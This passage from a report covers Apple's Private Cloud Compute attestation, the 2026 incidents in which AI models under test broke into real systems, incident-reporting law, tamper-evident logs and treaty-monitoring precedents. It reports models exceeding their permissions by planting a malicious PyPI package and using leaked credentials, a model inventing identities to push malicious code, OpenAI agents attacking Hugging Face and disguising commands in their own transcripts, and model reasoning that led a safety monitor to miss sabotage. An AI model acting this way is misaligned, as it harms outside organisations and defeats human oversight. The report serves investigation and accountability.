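A phone also needs evidence that the signing key belongs to a real PCC server. Apple photographs the components in high resolution at the factory, seals the server and inspects it again at the data centre. An offline CA then certifies the server's keys. According to EY's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026), each server must first pass five checks, and staff from three separate Apple teams must take part.

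An attestation is therefore reliable only if several conditions hold that the phone can't verify. The chip must keep its key secret, and the company certifying the chip must be honest and careful. The measurements must cover everything that affects how the server treats data. Someone must have examined the software that the hashes identify, and the phone must carry out the checks.

Apple controls nearly all of this on its own hardware. It designs and certifies the chips, approves the software and makes the phones. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security company's pre-launch assessment, warned that attestation would give users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owned the attestation keys. If Apple certified a key that it held outside any secure chip, it could sign attestations for software that wasn't running. A witness checking the log wouldn't detect this, because the log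 itself would still be in order.

### Who keeps the log and who checks it

Apple publishes the log and decides which releases go into it. In its public accounts of the system, Apple names no outside organisation that runs the log or cosigns its checkpoints. Apple calls the log "tamper-proof", but the property it describes is tamper evidence.

If Apple alone vouches for the log's contents, it could in principle create a split view, showing a few phones an extra release that researchers never see. A sound quorum of outside witnesses would prevent this. PCC hinders such an attack differently, through the relay and the untraceable tokens, which make it hard to pick out one person's requests. Users can also check on their own devices which software the servers attested to, although few are likely to compare it with the public log.

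Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers check the log's consistency, download each release and run it in a virtual machine on a Mac, where they can modify and debug it. Apple has also published source code for some components, including the one that creates and verifies attestations. It pays up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs arbitrary code on the servers.

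Apple has also commissioned an audit from the accountancy firm EY, which judged Apple's controls effective from May 2025 to April 2026. The audit covers how Apple prepares and certifies servers, which is useful because a software log can't show whether a chip is genuine. But EY gives no opinion on the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services. The report is intended for Apple, members of its research device programme and its business customers, and EY says other readers may not rely on it.

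### The move to Google's data centres

On 8 June 2026, Apple announced that PCC, which until then had run only on Apple's own chips, would also run on Google Cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the new servers will handle the most demanding work, including tasks in which the model uses software tools. They combine Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics chips and Google's Titan security chip. The Intel and NVIDIA parts provide confidential computing, hardware protection meant to keep a program's data hidden from the owner of the machine it runs on.

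Apple remains the only company that can approve PCC software, but it no longer makes all the hardware or controls the building. As a safeguard, it added an append-only ledger that lists every Google Cloud machine in the PCC fleet. It also requires hardware from at least two independent vendors to back the software attestation of any component that could leak user data if compromised.

Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that Google and Apple built an open-source version of the software that hosts PCC on these machines, so outsiders can inspect it. Apple also promised to publish all the binaries and to let some researchers use live servers in a special research mode. It said it would phase in the protections over a summer preview, and promised an updated security guide later in the year. EY's audit period had ended five weeks before the announcement.

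The change makes users less dependent on Apple's hardware alone. But *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) points out that it also adds suppliers, firmware and attestation systems that users have to trust.

### Google's and Meta's own services

In November 2025, Google announced a similar service for its own users, Private AI Compute, which is separate from the servers it hosts for Apple. Google supplies the chips, data centres and models, and on Pixel phones it also supplies the device. The launch announcement describes attestation but no log held by another organisation. The security company NCC Group reviewed the system that year and concluded that Google had tightly limited the exposure of user data, unless Google as an organisation decided otherwise. A log that only Google controlled would not remove that exception.

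Meta announced Private Processing for WhatsApp in April 2025. Jonathan Mortensen, the founder of a company that sells a similar service, called Meta's approach essentially identical to Apple's, according to AI Engineer. Meta's design goes further in one respect, because WhatsApp checks a server's measurements against a ledger that a third party holds. Meta would therefore have to win that party's cooperation or deceive it to get a secret release accepted. The third party doesn't have to judge whether the software protects privacy, so researchers still need to examine it.

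An outside ledger also depends on Meta's honesty, because Meta writes the WhatsApp app that checks the ledger. The same is true of Apple and Google, which write the software that does the checking on their own phones.

### What independent researchers found in PCC

Dittmar and colleagues reverse-engineered the software on Apple devices and confirmed that it follows the PCC protocol. They then altered the access tokens to test whether the servers enforced the published rules.

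PCC uses a long-lived token to show that a device is eligible, and one-time tokens for individual requests. Apple's documentation says the server verifies that the one-time tokens came from the long-lived token. However, requests still worked when the researchers combined tokens from two different Macs. They could also use a "one-time" token between two and five times. The servers accepted long-lived tokens with invalid signatures, although the published source code contains a check that should have rejected them.

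None of this exposed anybody's prompts, and an attacker would still have needed valid one-time tokens. But it shows the risk of judging a service by its source code. The check is in the code but seems to have been switched off. A setting could explain this, since a list of changes to Apple's security guide on the tracking site ConductAtlas mentions properties that Apple can configure while a server is running. An investigator would therefore need to know a server's settings as well as its release. Outsiders also can't rebuild the published programs from source to check that they match, because Apple hasn't released all the source or made the builds reproducible.

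A flaw in the server software was more serious. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the security company's founder, Drinor Selmanaj, received $150,000 for finding it. According to Belfiore's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (2026), a faulty check during start-up let Selmanaj write files with the system's highest privileges and divert data about AI requests to another machine. According to ThreatCluster's *Apple's Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), a machine-written summary, the diverted data included token counts, which measure length, but not the text of prompts or answers.

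An attacker would have needed a privileged position on the network, so an ordinary user couldn't have done this from a phone. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) lists every PCC release before 5E290.3 as affected. Apple had approved and logged those releases, so a phone that checked them correctly would still have sent data to a vulnerable server. After such a discovery, the log helps establish which servers ran affected software and for how long, but it can't show whether anyone else exploited the flaw.

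### Attacks on the hardware

Attacks on attestation hardware are harder to contain, because a stolen attestation key can make any software look approved. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on recent Intel and AMD servers. The attack required physical access to a server, control of its operating system and equipment costing less than $1,000. The researchers recovered Intel's attestation keys and could then forge statements that passed as genuine. They also showed that the attack could undermine the attestation of NVIDIA's confidential-computing chips.

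A few weeks earlier, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham had published Battering RAM, an attack that defeated protections on Intel and AMD servers using an older type of memory. Their device cost about $50, but someone had to install it in the machine. Intel and AMD say their products are not meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind.

These attacks cast doubt on only some attestations, and they matter most when whoever might cheat has physical access to the machine, as a cloud company does. PCC's first servers used neither Intel nor AMD processors, but its servers at Google use the Intel technology that TEE.fail attacked. Apple's requirement for two vendors should help, because one forged attestation would not be enough. But if the other vendor is Google, the requirement protects less against Google itself, which would control one of the two and have physical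 access to the machines. The ledger would not reveal that someone had tampered with a listed machine.

### Approved software and what it did

Husain and Nguyen tested how much a phone can infer from a valid attestation. Their example was Apple Reference Image, a camera mode from September 2026 that sends raw photographs to PCC, where Apple's software develops and signs them. They had no access to Apple's servers, so they built a small imitation with simulated attestation and a log.

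One program processed a photograph and kept nothing. A second did the same but also calculated how an AI model would change if trained on a small version of the photograph, and stored the result. Both programs were in the log and passed the same checks, and they returned byte-for-byte identical images for all 27 test photographs. Husain and Nguyen could reconstruct the small version almost perfectly from the 48 kilobytes that the second program stored.

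The experiment gives no reason to think Apple does this. The researchers put both programs in the log themselves, whereas Apple would have to publish the second one, and somebody might then find the hidden function. But a user can't detect that function from the attestation or the answers. Dittmar's team found that PCC's answers didn't depend on earlier requests, but a server that stored requests without using them in its answers would also have passed that test.

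Suppose an AI assistant running on Private Cloud Compute sends a confidential document to the wrong person. If the user's phone has kept the attestations, an investigator can compare them with the log to determine which software Apple had approved and which release was running on the servers the phone trusted. If the chips were sound, this could rule out an unapproved program. It could also identify other users of the same release.

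The investigator would not learn what the user asked, what the model answered or why it chose that recipient. PCC servers have no general-purpose logging and delete each request once they have answered it. Rerunning the same release would require the original request, and even then the model might give a different answer. The public log has no entry for the incident, so the investigator couldn't use it to check whether the incident happened. The evidence would have to come from the user's phone, the recipient or the systems that delivered the document.

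## The AI incidents of 2026 and the records behind them

In 2026, AI models under test broke into other organisations' computer systems, and several AI companies had to reconstruct what their models had done. Their main evidence was transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did during a run and the responses it received. In most cases the company that made the model held the transcripts and decided who could read them.

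Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, disclosed four such incidents between July and September. All four happened during security exercises in which a model has to break into a made-up company's systems and find a hidden piece of data. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but the test environment, built by an outside company called Irregular, was misconfigured and had an open connection. The models reached real systems and got into some of them without permission.

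### How Anthropic found the incidents

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search this prompted. Staff began checking 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. They notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July and published their findings on 30 July. The two organisations they had managed to reach by then had not noticed the intrusions.

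The earliest of these three incidents happened in April, so its transcript had been available for about three months. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Cloudflare had similarly missed the false certificates for 1.1.1.1.

The July search also missed an incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in August, staff were gathering transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, when they came across runs with internet access that the search had overlooked. One of these runs contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

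Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The larger search found all four again, which is reassuring, although Anthropic already knew what they looked like when it designed the search. Outsiders can't repeat the search without the archive. They also couldn't tell if the archive were incomplete, because nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the runs it should contain.

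### What outsiders could confirm

The incident with the most outside evidence involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter that company's database.

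Because PyPI is public, other people could investigate without Anthropic's help. *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter (Hakan, 2026), reports that someone using the name Boyd had correctly identified the package, apparently in early August. Anthropic also published the transcript of this run. It withheld the other transcripts to protect the organisations involved, which is a good reason, but the public has only Anthropic's summaries of those runs.

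If an affected organisation still has its server logs, it can search them once it knows the dates. The logs might show when someone connected and what they took, but wouldn't contain the model's instructions or reasoning.

| Anthropic's statement | Who else could check it |
|---|---|
| The package was public for less than an hour | PyPI |
| Models entered real organisations' systems | The organisations, from their server logs |
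| The prompts said there was no internet access | METR, from the transcripts |
| There were no other incidents as serious | Only someone with access to the whole archive |
| The transcripts are complete and unaltered | Only someone with an independent copy or an earlier hash |

METR signed an agreement to investigate all four incidents. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. With this generous access, METR could test much of Anthropic's account. But Anthropic would supply the transcripts, and it has not described any earlier commitment, such as a published hash, that METR could compare them with.

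### Two readings of the same transcripts

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. It relied mainly on the models' written reasoning, in which they repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. By September, it thought the models had interpreted the evidence in a way that let them continue, and that they had acted recklessly. It also said its July assessment had relied too heavily on the models' own statements.

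Several experiments led to this change. In one, Anthropic showed the responses that Mythos 5 had received during the PyPI incident, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the responses to come from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly said so in about 1% of its actions.

The researchers also reran the model from points in the transcript after adding evidence that the internet was real. At one of these points, the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but its actions barely changed. Only an unambiguous statement that a host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

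One of the more hopeful findings in July was that an internal research model had stopped its attack after identifying its target as real. When the researchers reran it from earlier points, it usually continued the attack, so the original outcome may have been luck. However, the reruns could not perfectly recreate the test environment, and Anthropic relied on other AI models to grade many of the results.

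The written reasoning could also mislead automated reviewers. Anthropic tested a monitor designed to check transcripts after a run for sabotage and extreme recklessness. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's claims to be in a simulation led it to treat the activity as allowed. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%.

A tamper-evident log would have preserved the misleading reasoning along with everything else. It could have shown that Anthropic interpreted the same transcript in July and September, but not which interpretation was right. The experiments also required access to the models, which a log of transcripts doesn't provide.

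### The UK government's test, Meta and Google

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, held the records in the case it reported. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system on 28 July through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They reviewed 122 runs of one exercise and found that ten included unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. They counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

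AISI published a first report on 4 August, a week after the discovery. Its test had internet access by design, unlike Anthropic's tests. AISI accepted that its choices had partly enabled the behaviour, and said it had found no evidence of real-world harm.

Anthropic later published its own assessment, alongside a further report by AISI. Anthropic counted nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 had affected real people or organisations. That fits AISI's total of ten if the remaining run was OpenAI's. Two organisations with different interests had examined the same events, which is a better check than one company reviewing itself.

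In one run, Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer did not accept it. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model told the maintainer that a warning was unfair. The maintainer was a real person who had seen the messages and could confirm or dispute that part of the account.

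Meta and Google have confirmed similar cases. CNN reported Meta's in August 2026 (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. A company has little reason to invent an intrusion by its own model, so these confirmations are good evidence that the intrusions happened, but much weaker evidence that the companies found every case.

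### What reviewers could verify at OpenAI

OpenAI's case shows how much outside reviewers can establish when they have extensive access to a company's records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They concluded that about 1,200 AI agents had used an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

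OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the reviewers pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI supplied a larger one, for a total of about 1,300. It also provided more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

To test whether the transcripts were complete, the reviewers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many of those agents' transcripts had small gaps, so the reviewers could read slightly over 90% of the activity. The check was useful because it compared two sets of records, although both came from OpenAI.

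Other points were harder to verify:

- The transcripts had no times for individual actions. The reviewers estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.
- OpenAI stated that the transcripts were unredacted. The reviewers saw no sign of redaction, but they had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure.
- OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved, so the reviewers couldn't question it or rerun it.
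- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By the day before, agents had gained administrator rights on the servers that held it. The reviewers thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the messages, but could not rule it out.

They also found that some agents had disguised commands in their own transcripts, though only in small and obvious tests.

The reviewers had so much material that they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse most of it. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

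*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* (Willison, 2026) describes an outage that the agents caused on 4 July. While fixing it, OpenAI deleted the messages the agents had left, before anyone knew that these were important evidence. The deletion looks like routine cleanup, but an append-only log would at least have shown that the messages had existed.

OpenAI learned that its models were responsible for the attack when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials. Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them. This exchange linked the two organisations' separate records of the attack.

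Hugging Face published its own technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. In September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* described further behaviour by the agents, which independent researchers had identified from traces on the public internet. Readers can compare both accounts with OpenAI's technical report, which METR did not see before publication and did not set out to confirm.

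Companies also influence what outside reviewers can publish. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, but METR could state whether the removals mattered to its conclusions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked under stricter terms, which let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions. In a later study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, the company removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this and lists the kinds of evidence affected, so readers at least know which kinds they can't check.

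### What the law requires

Several laws require AI companies to report serious incidents. They differ in who receives the report and how soon it is due, but none requires a company to give an outsider a copy or a hash of its logs before an incident occurs.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | Underlying records |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | National market surveillance authority | Usually 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 for the most urgent cases | Logs kept for at least six months; limits on altering the system |
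| EU AI Act, Article 55, for the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Company must document the incident |
| California's SB 53 | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | No outside copy of logs |
| New York's RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No outside copy of logs |

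The EU AI Act comes closest to protecting the evidence. It requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to record events automatically. After a serious incident, the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. This rule protects the system more clearly than the logs, and authorities who arrived later would have no independent way to detect a changed log entry.

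These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's "digital omnibus" amendments move the date to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines of two to 15 days for a first report, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. But the Act excludes some research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Anthropic's incidents happened in the kind of tests it runs before release, so it is unclear whether it had to report them.

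California's law took effect in January 2026. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries caused by stolen model weights or by loss of control over a model. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Anthropic's four incidents probably fall outside these definitions, since the company reported no injuries and no attempt by the models to evade oversight. Even for a qualifying incident, a company only has to provide a short description, not the transcripts.

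The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its 72-hour limit is much shorter than California's, but a fast report can be incomplete. Anthropic published its first account a week after starting its search, and had to add an incident and revise its explanation six weeks later.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 contains a separate set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Neither commitment sets a deadline for reporting incidents. An auditor could ask for logs to be protected against alteration, but one who arrives in December can't verify what a log contained in January unless the log was already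 protected then.

Companies still have good reasons not to falsify records. In the United States, for instance, destroying or falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime. Prosecutors must prove the alteration to get a conviction, and a tamper-evident log would make that easier.

### Logs that protect their own past

The simplest tamper-evident log for an AI agent is a hash chain that the company signs. Each time the agent acts, the program that carries out the action adds an entry. The program has to run somewhere the agent can't control, or the agent could feed it false entries. A company that holds the signing key can still change an entry, rebuild the chain and sign it again. DigiNotar's signed log files had a similar weakness.

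Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published a stronger design in the late 1990s, for ordinary computers that an intruder might take over. The logging machine starts with a secret key, A₀, and a trusted machine elsewhere keeps a copy. The logging machine uses the current key to compute a short authentication code for each new entry. It then replaces the key with its hash and deletes the old one:

Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ)

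Suppose an agent takes over the logging machine just before entry 500. It finds A₅₀₀ and can calculate every later key, so it can forge new entries. But it can't work backwards to A₄₉₉, so it can't change earlier entries without the trusted machine detecting it. It might still cut entries off the end undetected, unless the trusted machine has a record of how many there should be.

This would help against an agent that breaks out of its test environment, because it protects the record of how the agent got out. It doesn't stop the company from rewriting the record if the company also runs the trusted machine, since anyone with A₀ can recalculate all the keys.

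### Logs that outsiders can check

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, by Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach (2009), describes a log designed for an untrusted operator. The log uses a tree of hashes similar to Certificate Transparency's. Outside auditors keep the operator's checkpoints and request inclusion and consistency proofs.

They tested it with 80 million entries from ordinary computer logs. Proving that one entry belonged to the log took about 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for a simple hash chain. One processor core handled 1,750 entries a second, or 10,500 when other machines did the signing.

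AI agents act much more slowly than a log can record entries. The PyPI transcript has about 1,880 actions, and each of the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted at least ten hours, so the agent took roughly three actions a minute. At one entry per action, a single processor core from 2009 could have logged more than 30,000 such runs at once. A Merkle tree with one entry for each of the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's larger search would need inclusion proofs of only 29 hashes, or 928 bytes. Storing the transcripts and deciding who may read them would be much harder than computing the hashes.

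| Design | Can an agent that takes over the log rewrite earlier entries unnoticed? | Can the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Signed hash chain | Yes, if it gets the signing key | Yes |
| Schneier and Kelsey's changing keys | No | Yes, if it also holds the first key |
| Hash tree with outside auditors | Not entries covered by a checkpoint the auditors hold | Not entries covered by a checkpoint the auditors hold |

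The last design still needs a defence against split views, such as a quorum of witnesses. The company could also leave a run out of the log, and neither auditors nor witnesses would know.

### SCITT

The Internet Engineering Task Force has developed a general architecture for logging signed statements, called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). Its original purpose was to record claims about products such as software, for example who built a program or tested it. It works in four steps:

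1. An issuer, such as a software company, signs a statement.
2. It sends the statement to a transparency service, which checks it against a published policy. The policy might accept statements only from certain issuers.
3. The service adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a signed receipt containing an inclusion proof.
4. The issuer passes on the statement with its receipt, and the recipient can check both without contacting the service.

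A receipt is stronger evidence than an SCT because it shows that the statement is already in the log. An issuer can also register the same statement with several services and attach all their receipts, similar to how a certificate carries SCTs from different logs.

The architecture calls for a log that looks the same to everyone, but it doesn't require a quorum of outside witnesses. An AI company could run its own service, and a receipt from that service would be little better than the company's own signature. Anyone who receives a record of an AI incident would therefore need to know who runs the service and who else has checked its log.

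Developers could apply SCITT to AI tests without publishing the transcripts, because a statement only needs to contain a hash. If Anthropic had registered the hash of its January transcript with an independent service at the time, METR could have checked in the autumn that it was reading the same document. Registration would not have revealed the incident sooner, since the service would have received only a hash. It also wouldn't have shown whether the transcript was accurate when Anthropic registered it.

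A company could register its public reports in the same way. On 10 September, Anthropic corrected a report it had published the day before, which had overstated how long the package was available and how many neighbouring systems the research model had entered. Anthropic added a note about both changes. A company that edited a report without saying so would be easier to catch if the original's hash were in an independent log.

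## Records of computing power and the precedent of treaty monitoring

An AI company that logs its own tests controls both the machines and the record of what they did. Arms control experts faced the same difficulty decades ago. To check that a rival isn't testing nuclear weapons, a country wants sensors on the rival's territory, where the rival can reach the equipment and cables. Governments that agreed to limit AI development would have to check chips in each other's data centres, and several proposals for these checks borrow from treaty monitoring.

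### A sensor that neither side trusts

Gustavus Simmons worked on the problem at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. He called the country where the sensor stands the host, and the country that receives its readings the monitor. The monitor wants readings that the host can't forge. The host wants to read every message, because the monitor could otherwise use the sensor for spying. Other countries want to know that the monitor hasn't invented a violation.

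*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains why a single secret key doesn't work for treaty monitoring. The host can't read the sensor's messages without the key, but could forge them with it. The monitor could hand over each key after the message has been sent, but by then the message could already have leaked the host's secrets. A pair of keys avoids these problems. The sensor encrypts with one key, and the host uses the other to decrypt and check each message before forwarding it.

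In Simmons's example, a message is 48 bits of data followed by 16 zeros. If a host made up an encrypted message, the chance that it would decrypt to something ending in 16 zeros would be one in 65,536.

The monitor can still fabricate readings if it kept a copy of the sensor's key. In 1988, Simmons described a fuller solution in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*. Two or more parties each supply their own authentication for the sensor's data, and the system chains these together, so in effect every reading carries a signature from each party. Forging a reading takes all the keys, as with a witness quorum that includes every witness, so each party has to trust only the part it supplied. A party also can't discredit the data by leaking its own key, because the other signatures still hold. Nothing in the data has to stay secret, so an outside arbiter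 can check the readings.

Simmons assumed that the sensor worked and that cheating was limited to the data. If a host muffled an explosion, the sensor would still produce a properly signed record of a faint signal.

### Messages hidden in signatures

Signatures can also carry hidden messages through what Simmons called a subliminal channel. In the simplest case, the sensor secretly has two encryption keys, and the host's key decrypts the output of both. The host sees the expected reading either way. The monitor checks which key the sensor used and learns one extra bit, 0 for the first key and 1 for the second.

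Some signature schemes have room for much more. In one by Taher ElGamal, the signer has a secret number u and picks a new random number r for each message m. The signature is a pair (x, y). The signer computes x = wʳ modulo a prime p, where w is public, and then finds the y that solves

m = ux + ry (mod p − 1).

A dishonest signer replaces r with the hidden message. The signature remains valid, and outsiders expect r to look random anyway. An accomplice who knows the signing key u can solve the equation for r and read the message. The accomplice could also use the key to forge signatures, but a monitor that built the sensor may already have it.

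The worry came from a real plan that the United States was considering in 1978. Simmons (1998), in *The history of subliminal channels*, recalls that the plan would have let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The messages needed signatures that the Soviet Union could verify and the United States could not forge. Ten hidden bits are enough to identify one silo in 1,000, so even a tiny subliminal channel could have revealed the missiles' locations.

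### The nuclear test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. Its organisation, the CTBTO, collects data from seismic, underwater sound, low-frequency sound and radioactivity stations around the world. Host countries usually operate the stations on their own territory.

A 1996 Sandia report, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended public-key authentication at all critical stations. This method suits a treaty with many members because all of them can check the signatures. The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, now runs a system of keys and certificates much like the web's. Its *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations* describes a course in April 2026 that taught station operators to generate key pairs and to request and install certificates.

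Member states get the data through secure accounts. According to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, they receive the location, time, depth and magnitude of a suspected test within hours. Many governments therefore hold the same record, although it isn't open to the public the way a certificate log is.

An accusation made on 6 February 2026 was a difficult case for the record. The US official Thomas DiNanno said that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and hidden it by decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to weaken the shock waves. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests.

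On the day of the accusation, the CTBTO (2026) said its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the alleged time. On 17 February, another US official gave the time as 9:18 GMT and the magnitude as about 2.75. In a second statement that day, the CTBTO (2026) said the network had recorded two very small seismic events at 9:18, 12 seconds apart. Its two statements are compatible because the network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far too small for anyone to determine their cause from the network's data alone.

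Other experts could not settle the question either. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a small signal with strong compressional waves, which can point to an explosion. But earthquakes sometimes produce the same pattern, and NORSAR had only one high-quality station, so it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no sign of a test in satellite images, but the think tank considered the public evidence inconclusive.

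Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the network's data for 21 to 23 June again, this time looking for signals that resembled those of known events in the region. The search produced 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June, but the organisation's official bulletin lists only one for the three days. Their timing suggests that most came from mining and other industry. No analyst has reviewed these automatic detections, but the result shows that a signed and complete record can contain much that its keepers never reported.

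Decoupling makes the dispute hard to settle. Liang cites a 2012 US National Academies report, which estimated that setting off an explosion in a rock cavity reduces its apparent size by a factor of 20 to 40. A 300-tonne test would then look like one of 8 to 15 tonnes. The treaty allows on-site inspections only after it enters into force, and nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it first have not done so. The public argument was about what the signals meant, not whether someone had altered the data. The signatures and shared copies had protected the data, but they could not show what caused a faint signal.

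A host can also stop sending data. On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a Russian missile test site killed five employees of the state nuclear company. Two days later, Russian radioactivity stations began going offline. *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reports that only two of the seven were transmitting by 13 August, and that two more had resumed by 20 August. Russian officials blamed network problems, and a deputy foreign minister said that sending data was voluntary. *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (Reuters, in The Moscow Times, 2019) notes that analysts suspected tampering because Russia operates the stations.

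No signature could have forced Russia to transmit data, but the gap was visible because the other members knew which stations existed and expected regular transmissions from each. A record of AI computing would need a similar list of what should be reporting.

### What a record of AI computing would contain

Developers train a large AI model by running a program on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The program processes training data and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A training run's size is the number of arithmetic operations it uses. A treaty or law might ban runs above a certain size or require approval for them.

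To check such a rule, an inspector would need a register of each chip's serial number, owner and location, and a record of what the chips did, detailed enough to link each one to a particular training run. The activity record is harder to produce than the register, which is an ordinary inventory, because permitted and forbidden runs use the same hardware and differ mainly in their code and data.

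Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed one of the first detailed systems. It worked like this:

1. Chip makers and governments track each specialised chip from the factory, so inspectors know who owns it.
2. At random moments, the chip's built-in software pauses it and copies the weights in its memory to the owner's storage. It also hashes them and keeps the hash where the owner can't change it.
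3. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random and examine them physically. They check the serial number, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
5. For each hash, the owner must produce the transcript of a run that would have led to those weights. The two sides test this by re-running samples of the training under conditions that keep the data confidential.

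The snapshots have to be taken at random moments, or the owner could load harmless weights just before each one. The hash commits the owner to the weights in the snapshot, so different ones can't be substituted later. It would also be very hard to invent a second training run that produced exactly the same weights. Repeating the whole training run would take as much computing as the original, and even an honest repeat may not match exactly because of small differences in how chips do arithmetic. Shavit left the design of a reliable test as an open problem.

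Part of the mechanism had a precedent. NVIDIA had already used chip software to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards.

### How many chips to inspect

Shavit calculated the number of inspections based on the share of the owner's chips used in the forbidden run, the chance that such a chip holds a snapshot, and how sure the inspectors want to be.

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 314 of them for a year on a forbidden run of about 10²⁵ operations. If a chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, the chance that it took at least one in the past 30 days is 1 − e⁻³, or 95%. A randomly chosen chip therefore has a probability of 0.00314 × 0.95, or about 0.3%, of exposing the run. To have a 90% chance of catching it, inspectors need to examine n chips over the year, where

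(1 − 0.00298)ⁿ = 0.1,

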